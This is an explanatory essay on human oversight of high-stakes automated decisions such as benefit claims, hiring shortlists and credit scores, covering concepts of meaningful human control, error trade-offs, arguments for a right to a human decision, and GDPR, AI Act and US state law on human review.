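# Human oversight of high-stakes AI decisions, and the machine errors accepted in exchange

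## What human oversight of a high-stakes decision involves

Public agencies, employers, banks, courts and hospitals use software to help make decisions about people. Some of these decisions are high-stakes, meaning that they seriously affect a person's rights, livelihood, liberty or health. Human oversight means arranging for people to monitor the software's outputs and be able to correct, refuse or stop them. The term covers a caseworker who reads a whole file and rejects the software's suggestion, but it is ordinarily also used for one who clicks "approve" several hundred times a day. Anyone who sets up such a process has to decide what the person is there to do and which mistakes are tolerable.

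### One benefit claim, from form to appeal

When a woman who has lost her job applies to her city for a subsistence benefit, software may add income records from other agencies to her form. A clerk may compare the result with her papers, or nobody may. The records might contradict what she declared, or she might be in a hardship that no document shows. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says that in both cases a welfare system should alert a person and, if necessary, hand over the claim. The EDPS also warns against assuming that the handover will happen if nobody has built a mechanism for it.

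Next, a model turns the record into a score or a label. Amsterdam piloted such a system, Smart Check, from April to July 2023. According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, it labelled applications as worth investigating and showed which data had led to the label. People choose the data, the model and the cut-off months earlier, but that does not involve considering this woman's claim. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that designing a model which scores job candidates does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement in the result.

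The caseworker then receives the label as a recommendation. The software has already selected which data count and drawn inferences from them, which narrows the caseworker's choice. In Amsterdam, the caseworker still decided whether to investigate, but the city abandoned the system anyway. It had revised the model after tests showed bias, yet some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

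When the claimant is notified of the decision, she may learn that she has been refused without learning that software was involved. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, found that people often do not know when AI is affecting them. Contestation, the affected person's ability to learn of a decision, get reasons, challenge it and have it changed, depends on what the notice contains. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, argues that notice, reasons and redress belong in the same system as technical monitoring, because the operator is not the only person whose agency is at stake.

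If she appeals, a machine may be involved again. Nevada has been introducing a Google tool for unemployment appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a process in which the tool compares the hearing transcript with similar cases and with state and federal law, and drafts a decision in about two minutes. An appeals referee then spends three to five minutes checking the draft before issuing the ruling. An agency spokesperson later told The Nevada Independent that the human check takes 10 to 30 minutes. The tool was less accurate than the agency wanted, which delayed the rollout, according to an Associated Press story in the Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

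### In the loop and on the loop

The same software can sit in this chain under very different arrangements. Under automation, its output takes effect without a person deciding the case, and the refusal letter goes out on its own. Under augmentation, a person decides the case with the machine's help. (Researchers who measure augmentation set a higher bar: the assisted person has to do better than that person would alone.)

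Engineers and lawyers usually use the metaphor of a loop to describe the person's position. A human in the loop must act before the output takes effect. A human on the loop watches a process that runs by itself and can intervene in it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds "human out of the loop" for systems that run without human input and "human in command" for people who make high-level decisions about what a system does. In practice, the terms are imprecise. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of US legislation, found bills that could mean a person who decides from the outset, one who is available on request, or one who is involved only on appeal.

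Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to drop the spatial picture and ask what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be made without the person's contribution, the involvement is constitutive, and the person works as a gate. If the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, the involvement is corrective, and the person works as a switch. They place the boundary between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Doing nothing therefore blocks the suggestion at level five but lets it through at level six, a change the scale treats as one more increment of machine authority.

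Corrective involvement also varies with its timing. A supervisor who can withdraw a refusal before the letter goes out can help that claimant. Baum and Laux call this synchronous, even if the refusals wait overnight in a batch, because the intervention comes before the decision takes effect. An auditor who reads last month's refusals can only improve later decisions. A policy team can also bar the system in advance from refusing certain claimants, such as anyone with dependent children. This counts as corrective only if the team can review the results and revise the limit while the system is in use; otherwise, the limit is part of the system's design.

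Now suppose that the caseworker must sign every decision and signs whatever the software recommends without opening the file. His involvement is constitutive because no decision can be issued without him, but he corrects nothing, since an automatic signature would give every claimant the same outcome. His signature therefore puts a human in the loop without providing oversight. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially, and who is in a position to do so. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on those recommendations to treat the system as if it ran by itself.

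Nevada's referee is a gate by this test. Whether the referee is also a check depends on what happens in those minutes and on whether the referee forms a judgement independently of the machine, which the causal test leaves out. A referee who held the hearing can compare the draft with their memory of what the witnesses said. Someone who sees only the draft and the passages it cites has much less to compare it with. State senator Skip Daly described his worry about the tool to The Nevada Independent: "you get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it". This is a fair lay description of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it wrong.

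One can object that the distinction is too clean for a benefits office, where the person who must sign is very often also expected to catch mistakes. Baum and Laux accept that one employee can hold both roles but think this creates a conflict, because someone whose action keeps the process moving is part of it and loses critical distance. Their main remedy is a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate the layer in which people and software do the task from the layer that oversees it. They divide the second layer into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. In the benefits office, these roles might belong to a senior caseworker who can halt a refusal, an analyst who tracks refusal rates by group, and a compliance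 officer who can demand that the model be retrained. The objection has some force against the terminology, because a caseworker who reads carefully and refuses to sign has corrected something, but it is still worth asking separately whether the process stops without this person and whether this person would stop a wrong decision.

### What "meaningful" adds

Regulators and committees have responded to sign-offs without real review by asking for "meaningful" involvement, and the law has its own tests for it. The word came into this debate from weapons policy. *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy on autonomous weapons by the campaign group Article 36, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. This required adequate information about the target and the context, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.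 Article 36 (2016) set out the two premises behind the phrase. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without cognitive clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise also applies to a caseworker who signs off on a decision without real review.

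Critics complained that "meaningful" human control was a vague term. Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be equally vague until somebody specified the elements of control, and that the term was meant to start that discussion. A less noticed problem is that people often leave out what is to be controlled. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the phrase was spreading without the words "over individual attacks", so speakers could mean control over a weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. The same ambiguity arises in benefits decisions, where an agency can have firm control of its scoring system as a whole but none over the refusal of a particular claim.

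In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical theory of meaningful human control and argued that the concept should apply outside the military. They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

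Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It should grant the woman's claim if she is entitled and not otherwise, across a wide range of possible situations, including ones the designers had not seen. Good results on past cases are therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that successfully separated wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background. A fraud model that relied on an accidental feature of past fraudulent forms would fail in the same way, however good its record.

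Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system can understand its capabilities and likely effects, and also understands that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets both requirements. The same gap would arise if a software supplier and a benefits manager were in those positions. The agency can't close it just by naming a responsible person. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, stresses that this person needs suitable training and a system that makes it feasible to act on the responsibility.

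Neither condition requires a person to act on every case, so the philosophers disagree with Article 36, which wanted a positive human action for each attack. On their account, a benefit system with nobody in the loop could be under meaningful control, while one with a signature on every file could fail both conditions. The account does not specify whose reasons the system should track. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track proximal reasons impeccably while failing to track distal ones. In a benefits office, the proximal reason might be a manager's wish to clear the backlog, and the distal one the purpose of the benefit. A system can also be under full control and serve a bad policy. Kozlovski adds that the account has difficulty with cases in which the reasons, properly weighed, do not favour one option over another. If software picks one of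 two equally deserving applicants for a discretionary hardship payment, it is hard to see what reasons it would be tracking.

### Two kinds of error, and the trade-off

A system that flags claims for investigation can make two kinds of error: a false positive, where it flags a valid claim, and a false negative, where it misses a claim it should have flagged. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are not entitled to the benefit, and that the system flags 120 applications, 70 of them correctly. It has made 80 errors, of which 50 are false positives and 30 are false negatives. The names depend on what the model predicts, so in a model that predicts entitlement, a wrongly refused claimant is a false negative. When a flag leads only to an investigation, a false positive subjects an honest claimant to an intrusive inquiry, and she loses the benefit only if the inquiry also goes wrong. Under full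 automation, where the flag itself triggers the refusal, she loses the benefit at once.

The first form of the trade-off is that keeping people as the deciders may reduce accuracy. If caseworkers would make 110 errors on the same 1,000 claims and the machine would make 80, an agency that keeps the caseworkers in charge accepts 30 more errors in exchange for control. People working with the software may make no more errors than the machine alone, or even fewer, if they catch at least as many mistakes as they introduce, but the agency can't take that for granted. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, and the EDPS lists the belief that combined human and machine systems work better as a flawed assumption.

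The second form concerns the kind of error more than the number. Using a machine that people can control may mean accepting mistakes that no person would make. Article 36 listed predictable and transparent technology among the elements of control. A fixed table of rules is about as predictable and transparent as software gets, but it will refuse a claimant in obvious distress because one document is missing. More flexible systems also make strange mistakes. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote that the language models of the time made errors at seemingly random points, with the same confidence as their correct answers, whereas people tend to go wrong at the edge of what they know and often say so. They also noted that some of this apparent strangeness, such as sensitivity to how a question is worded, has human parallels. A distinctive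 machine error is a mistake that a competent person with the same file would almost never make. Such errors make oversight harder because a supervisor who has spent years checking colleagues' work has learned to look where colleagues go wrong.

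## Reasons to keep a person in the decision, and the case against

An agency that accepts extra errors to keep people in charge needs a reason, and what those people should do depends on that reason. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize policymakers for rarely specifying what a person added to an automated process is there to do. They list nine roles, including correcting the output, taking over when the system fails, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of whoever it affects, and answering for the result. The other four, which have less to do with the individual case, are slowing the process down, linking the system to its users, preserving a job, and showing that something has been done about automation. One employee can fill several of these roles, but only some of them make decisions more accurate.

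Political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision* (2026). They include the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq concluded that nothing justifies such a right in general. Huq considered four possible justifications: accuracy across the whole population, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to act on reasons and treat people individually, and the effects on society. The article covers decisions that governments make in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as welfare eligibility and bail, so its conclusion does not extend to most trials.

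### Unusual cases

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because someone looked into the result. The story, which Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, illustrates the most familiar argument for having a person check what software produces. Any statistical rule will fit some people badly, and a person can often notice a relevant fact that the software cannot use.

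This gives the person a corrective role. Crootof and colleagues distinguish correcting factual errors and bias from what they call situational correction, where the output is reasonable in general but wrong in the case at hand. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can adjust the estimate.

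Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that could accuse people of fraud without human review. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them did not monitor and, if they did not reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93 per cent of its determinations wrong. Huq's short essay in Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, gives a figure of about 85 per cent of 40,195 claims. Both put the error rate at about 44 per cent when a person was involved. The gap is weak evidence that staff reduced errors, since they may have handled different claims, and 44 per cent is still a very high error rate.

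Huq replies that one rescued claimant is little evidence about the total, because people who can correct the machine can also replace its correct outputs with incorrect ones. He cites studies in which probation officers overrode risk tools and made the predictions less accurate. He also cites US federal sentencing. After the Supreme Court decided in 2005 that judges no longer had to follow numerical guidelines, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. The probation studies are better evidence, because no later outcome can show that a sentence was correct, and Huq concedes that disparity alone does not prove a flaw.

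An agency could have people review only refusals, to try to correct the wrong ones while avoiding most of the harm that human overrides cause. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts a similar rule, under which the system may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. Huq considers an even narrower version, in which only people who missed the cut-off by a small margin can appeal. The objection is that applicants whom the system rightly refused will appeal too, and reviewers have no easy way to tell them apart from people wrongly refused, like Catherine Taylor. Each reversal of a correct refusal also does harm, which in a bail case could be a violent crime. Wealth and education are likely to affect who appeals. *AllotNet*'s rule avoids this last problem, because a person sees every proposed rejection whether or not the applicant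 appeals, but it does nothing to prevent wrong overrides.

Huq would rather repair the tool, since a missing fact that hurt one applicant will hurt others. That is good advice for the next version of the software, but it would not have got Taylor her housing assistance, and some circumstances are so rare that no training data will ever cover them.

### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) also start from the people a rule doesn't fit, but they reach a different conclusion. Every rule learned from data has exceptions, who are exceptions through no fault of their own. Nobody can identify them all in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the rule is right about a particular person. They argue that a decision-maker should therefore not presume that the rule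 fits someone, and should inflict serious harm only after taking due care to rule out that the person is an exception. The care required increases with the possible harm.

They describe four ways in which exceptions arise. The training data may contain too few people of a certain kind, or the model may be too simple to capture the real pattern. An agency may use the model on a population unlike the one it learned from. Or the model may lack the information needed to distinguish two kinds of people. For example, a computer science department that selects graduate students only by undergraduate subject and grades misses applicants with years of relevant work experience.

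Giving the model more information about each person, which Cen and Raghavan call individualisation, reduces epistemic uncertainty (from not knowing enough) but can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty (from randomness in the event itself). Extra detail can even be counterproductive. If a medical model compares a patient with similar past patients, adding height and weight for every year of life would leave hardly any who still count as similar. Cen and Raghavan's extreme case is a newborn whom the state would lock up for life on a prediction of murder, which no amount of information available at birth would justify.

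So the decision-maker has to weigh the harm, the degree of individualisation and the remaining uncertainty. Cen and Raghavan don't supply a formula, but a simple one shows how the balance could work. If wrongly refusing a claim does nine times as much harm as wrongly paying one, refusal minimises expected harm only when there is more than a 90 per cent chance that the claimant is not entitled.

The right is different from a right to a correct decision. A judge who sentenced by tossing a coin would violate it even when the result was right, and a careful system could make a mistake without violating it. This matters because mistakes are often invisible. A defendant who is denied bail can never prove that they would have come to court. Cen and Raghavan propose that the affected person should instead be able to challenge how the agency dealt with harm, individualisation and uncertainty. The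 agency could answer that doing better would take excessive resources or hurt other people disproportionately, and the person could respond with a workable alternative. They argue that people currently have to contest an average, which usually favours the organisation that cites it.

Huq replies to the general demand for individual treatment that governments already require seat belts and vaccinations on the basis of population statistics, that a machine can be given individual evidence, and that an official can rely on a stereotype. Huq does distinguish prediction from blame, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes for that reason that it is blue now, while a friend walking past believes it because the screen looks blue. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner was unlucky, but the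 friend may have a problem with their eyesight. The friend's evidence depends on what actually happened, and only penalties based on that kind of evidence deter people, because behaving differently would change the evidence. Statistical evidence may therefore be good enough for predicting who will miss a court date but unsuitable for finding that someone has committed fraud. On that reasoning, a system such as MiDAS should not have been used to make findings of fraud, whatever its error rate.

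The seat-belt comparison is a weaker reply to Cen and Raghavan. Everyone shares the small burden of wearing a seat belt, whereas detention before trial is a severe burden on the people the rule picks out, and their test gives most weight to that difference. However, the right they propose still allows an algorithm to make the final decision if it takes proper account of uncertainty, for instance by not refusing anyone when its confidence is too low.

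### Being heard and getting reasons

Someone subject to a serious decision should be able to present their case and learn why the decision was made. An automated process cannot respond to a point its designers did not anticipate, and often cannot give reasons the person can use. If both premises are true, a human has to hear the case and explain the result. Crootof and colleagues call this the justificatory role. They cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though where the data came from mattered far more. The legal scholar Courtney Cox considers arguments from explanation the strongest in the debate.

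Huq doubts that the law values participation for its own sake. A defendant who chooses a lawyer lets someone else speak, and a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as any algorithm. The state also often gives no reasons for police stops, statutes or the Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case. And where the law fixes which facts are relevant, a new consideration can't change the outcome. For example, driving carefully is no defense to breaking a speed limit of 50 miles per hour. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) also reject a general right to one, arguing that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

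These points are stronger against a right to take part for its own sake than against a right to correct the record. Taylor needed someone to notice that the existing entry was wrong, rather than a chance to introduce a new consideration, and a wrong entry does more damage when the list of facts is closed. The examples of unexplained state action also show only what governments do, which Huq accepts is a rough guide to what they should do.

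The premise that software cannot give reasons is weaker now that tools such as Nevada's draft whole rulings, but fluent reasons may not be the ones that produced the result. Crootof and colleagues warn that a person who explains a recommendation without understanding its basis offers little more than an after-the-fact rationalisation. The warning applies equally to a generated letter. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that these duties cover both what decision-makers know and what they do. An opaque system can lead an agency to violate these duties, and on this account a clear letter would not make up for a failure to consider the claimant properly.

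### Dignity, and someone to answer for the decision

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two dignity arguments. In the strong form, a machine that makes a serious decision about someone reduces them to their data, and a human decider shows respect simply by being human. In the weak form, respect means things a person can provide, such as attention to circumstances and a chance to object. The weak form adds little to the arguments about hearings and individual treatment.

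*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) defends the strong form of the argument, that respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision when fundamental interests are at stake, especially life and liberty. On this view, software cannot own a decision, however good it becomes, so a machine's decision can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it was right. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, makes a similar argument about whether English law should enforce an autonomous system's ruling in a construction dispute. Meliniotis's reason is that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgement, not that current systems have technical weaknesses.

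Huq argues that "dignity" is too vague a word to decide much. One survey found that US Supreme Court justices used it in five different senses. Huq also points out that the human decider may cause the indignity. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger reviews the claimant's failings and may dislike her, and she might well prefer a computer. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, adds that eBay customers who use its fully automated dispute tool are more inclined to use eBay again than customers who never had a dispute.

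These observations about how people feel are evidence against the claim that people generally find human decisions more respectful. They do not answer the argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, because who must take responsibility for a decision does not depend on who is more pleasant to deal with. However, that argument is strongest for decisions about prison and life-or-death treatment, and much weaker for loans. A caseworker who signs files without reading them would also fail to meet its standard.

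A related argument is that a person must be answerable when a serious decision does harm, because nobody can discipline software or make it ashamed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) shows why this matters even where people would welcome a machine. Two firms in a dispute might prefer an AI arbitrator because it is cheaper and faster, and because they can't agree on an impartial human. But a human judge has to follow legal principles, can be overruled on appeal and can face consequences for misconduct. The paper leaves open how to build an equivalent for AI systems that act independently.

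The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because the person who answers for a decision need not be the one who makes it. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold someone responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision, as a doctor using advisory software is supposed to have. A reviewer who lacks these is more likely to be a scapegoat, a risk that *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* also raises. An agency head who chose the system, had it tested and can switch it off may be a better person to hold responsible, and comes closer to meeting the philosophers' tracing condition.

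### Mercy, discretion and control over the rules

An official can apply a rule correctly and still produce a result that is too harsh for the person concerned. Relief then means setting that result aside for reasons the rule leaves out. If those reasons are too varied to write down in advance, somebody needs the power to depart from the rule. Huq answers that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, and that an official can sometimes show mercy after a machine has made its classification. Both points are fair, but an agency may still have good reason to preserve this discretion even if no individual is entitled to it.

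American sentencing gives some idea of what happens when rules remove discretion. In the 1970s, many states made the death penalty automatic for certain crimes. Juries responded by refusing to convict some murderers, and in 1976 the Supreme Court required consideration of the individual offender and the circumstances. Mandatory minimum sentences for other crimes shifted power to prosecutors, who choose the charge out of public view. Cen and Raghavan use this history to argue for attention to exceptions, but it also suggests that discretion tends to move elsewhere. A rigid benefits tool, for example, might give more power to whoever enters the data.

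The last argument for human deciders is democratic control. Legislatures often leave criteria open, and officials and courts work out over time what "hardship" or "dangerous" should mean. A trained model needs a fully specified target from the start, so automation settles these questions early and may leave them to whoever chooses the target. Keeping people in the decision leaves the questions open to revision. It can also make a power harder to use. Huq notes that a power that is easier to use will probably be used more, and gives the example of drones that kill without a human operator.

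Huq has some sympathy with these arguments but thinks that other institutions can revise the rules just as well, and that scattered individuals exercising a personal right will do little to restrain a powerful state. The model in *AllotNet* shows one way to separate the two kinds of control, since people set the weights it gives to different considerations as well as judging individual cases. Human control can also reduce accuracy. In 2018, community pressure led the city of Flint, Michigan, to give up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. The residents may have had good reasons to distrust the city, but when people made the choices instead, they found defective pipes far less often.

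### What quantification does to a decision

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to two popular arguments for automation: that people decide so badly that machines must be better, and that people and machines do better together. They say both arguments treat the machine as making the same decision as a person, only with fewer mistakes. They argue that decisions about people have important aspects that are hard to measure, and that using software gives more weight to the aspects that are easy to measure, which changes the decision itself.

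Solove and Matsumi use university admissions as one example. Ranking applicants by grades and test scores would be the most consistent method, but a university may also want someone with an unusual background or a class with a mixture of interests. Sentencing is a harder case. A tool can try to predict reoffending, but it can't determine how much reoffending should count towards the sentence, because that depends on what one thinks punishment is for. A judge given a precise-looking number may stop considering that question. Solove and Matsumi also defend emotion, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions involve an awareness of what is valuable. On that view, a decision-maker that feels nothing would lack part of what moral reasoning requires.

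They even see some benefit in human inconsistency. If employers have different prejudices, one may hire an applicant whom another rejected, but a widely used hiring model can reject the same applicant at every employer that uses it.

One reply is that people quantify too. Solove and Matsumi's own example is the ranking of American law schools, which applicants rely on despite years of complaints that it is crude. Another reply is that the technology has changed. Software that reads a hearing transcript takes in much more than a row of numbers, so the claim about lost information is weaker for today's language models than for a risk score. The claim about values still holds, because somebody has to decide how much reoffending should matter, and Huq agrees that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component. They disagree about which decisions those are. Huq treats bail and parole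 largely as predictions, whereas Solove and Matsumi think that choosing to base a decision on the prediction is already a moral choice.

In their essay, they argue that people are bad at reviewing algorithms, deferring to the output or departing from it in ways that make the result less accurate. If that is right, a reviewer at the end of the process will not restore what was lost when the decision was quantified. Their argument is a much stronger reason to keep software out of certain decisions, or to limit it to narrow questions within them, than to add a person who approves a score.

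### A better machine, or a duty to use it

Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and argues that Taylor was owed "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". Huq uses "well-calibrated" to mean that the tool should not rely on flawed training data, should meet common industry standards of performance, and should respect due process, privacy and equality, although Huq leaves much of the detail for later. This is broader than the statistical meaning, which is that a model's probabilities match what happens, so that about 30 per cent of the people it gives a 30 per cent risk do what it predicted.

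Psyche's essay explains why audits or an ombudsman should enforce this right. In 2020, the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated grades for 175,000 students, partly from data about their schools. If such estimates favour wealthier schools, and wealthier families are also better at appealing, individual appeals will raise their children's grades further and leave everyone else's unchanged. An auditor can examine how the errors are distributed across all students and require the designers to justify their choices against the best available technology.

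An audit does little for the person who has already lost her benefit. Huq replies that an error is not in itself a wrong, since criminal courts, by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, also accept that they will convict some innocent people. The comparison gives Huq limited support, because criminal courts also allow appeals, and it would be odd to adopt their tolerance for error without that safeguard.

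Lobel (2024) goes further in *Automation Rights*. She argues that organisations should use the safest and fairest method available, as existing duties of care already require in part, and that for some tasks this method is now a machine. She concludes that people should sometimes have a right to demand automation, that organisations should sometimes have a duty to provide it, and that the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention. She says critics apply a double standard when they list a machine's failures without asking how often people fail. She wants people and machines compared on performance, scale and access, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability. Her best precedent is from aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

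The demand for a fair comparison is hard to fault, and opponents of automation often ignore it. But aviation is an easy case, because everyone agrees that aircraft should not collide and can see when they do. It is harder to show that a bail tool does better, because nobody observes whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Lobel also believes that risk tools in criminal justice reduce racial bias overall. But Huq cites proofs that common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, so somebody has to choose a measure of fairness before anyone can say whether a person or a tool is fairer. A duty to automate makes most sense where the goal is settled and the outcome is visible, and bail meets neither condition very well.

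### Which arguments need a person to decide

Few of these arguments require a person to decide every case. *Bearing the Moral Weight* requires it for decisions about life and liberty, because its argument depends on who is responsible for the decision. Solove and Matsumi's argument requires it wherever officials settle disputed values case by case, as a judge does when weighing the risk of reoffending against other considerations. Part of the argument from democratic control requires people to keep deciding at least some cases, because open criteria develop only through such decisions. In the cases these arguments cover, no decision should take effect until a person has approved it, and that person has to form their own judgement.

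A good appeal would be enough for the interest in being heard and getting reasons, for the weak dignity argument and for mercy. The claimant needs someone who will listen to her, consider facts the software lacked and change the result, even when it follows correctly from the rule. The right to be an exception requires such an appeal too, but the agency must also check beforehand whether the rule fits. An appeal can easily exist only on paper. Under MiDAS, people who never saw the questionnaire could not answer it, and the deductions started anyway. Notice therefore has to reach the claimant, and where the harm is hard to undo, the appeal has to come before the decision takes effect. Huq's worry about who appeals is a good reason to send the most serious refusals to a person automatically. An appeals officer can answer for one ruling, but responsibility also requires a more senior person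 to answer for the system.

The arguments from error and bias correction, and most of the argument from unusual cases, no longer hold once the machine is good enough that a reviewer's wrong overrides do at least as much harm as the corrections prevent. A machine that is more accurate than a person on average may not have reached that point, because a less accurate reviewer can still improve on its decisions if the two make mistakes on different cases, a condition called complementarity. That point may come much sooner for routine claims than for unusual ones.

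## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Legislators have generally required human involvement in automated decisions without first establishing that it makes those decisions more accurate. Their laws differ in what triggers the requirement. EU and UK data protection law applies when software has in effect decided alone, while the EU's AI Act regulates whether people can oversee a system. Newer laws in Colorado and California apply depending on how much the software's output influenced the decision, and some of them let the affected person ask for a human to review it.

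Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a warehouse manager job. Its software scores and ranks them and proposes the top 20 as a shortlist. A recruiter scrolls through the 20 names, opens a few applications and clicks "approve". The company interviews those 20 and rejects the other 380. One of the rejected applicants, ranked 143rd, has done the same work for six years under a job title the software did not recognise.

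All but the last of these laws could apply to that shortlist, depending on where the company and the applicants are:

| Law | What brings a decision within it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based solely on automated processing | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | 5 February 2026 |
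| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a system that the Act classes as high-risk | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An output that materially influences a consequential decision | 1 January 2027, with enforcement paused |
| California privacy regulations | A significant decision that a business makes from an output without human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
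| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal for which an employer relies solely or primarily on an automated system | 1 July 2027 |

### Was the decision solely automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

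A decision can still count as "solely" automated when a recruiter clicks to approve it. Under guidelines that the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A person who routinely applies machine-made profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

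In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to scores that one organisation produces and another uses. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The judges worried about a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank usually could not explain the score. They also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which protects people whether or not they object.

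In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that specialist staff had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and concluded that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. A company that relies on human involvement should therefore expect to have to prove that the involvement was real.

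The 380 rejected applicants have a good argument that the software decided their cases. The recruiter played some part in choosing the 20, but nobody looked at applicant 143, and interviewing the 20 carefully would not change that. SCHUFA concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so applying it to a company that both runs the ranking and acts on it is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

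The company might reply that it had to automate in order to hire anyone. The regulators accept this argument in their guidelines for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, which could not practically find suitable candidates without an automated sift. The argument is much weaker with 400 applications. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting this part of Article 22 so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make the argument much easier to use, although the company would still have to provide human intervention on request. The existing wording applies until an amendment takes effect.

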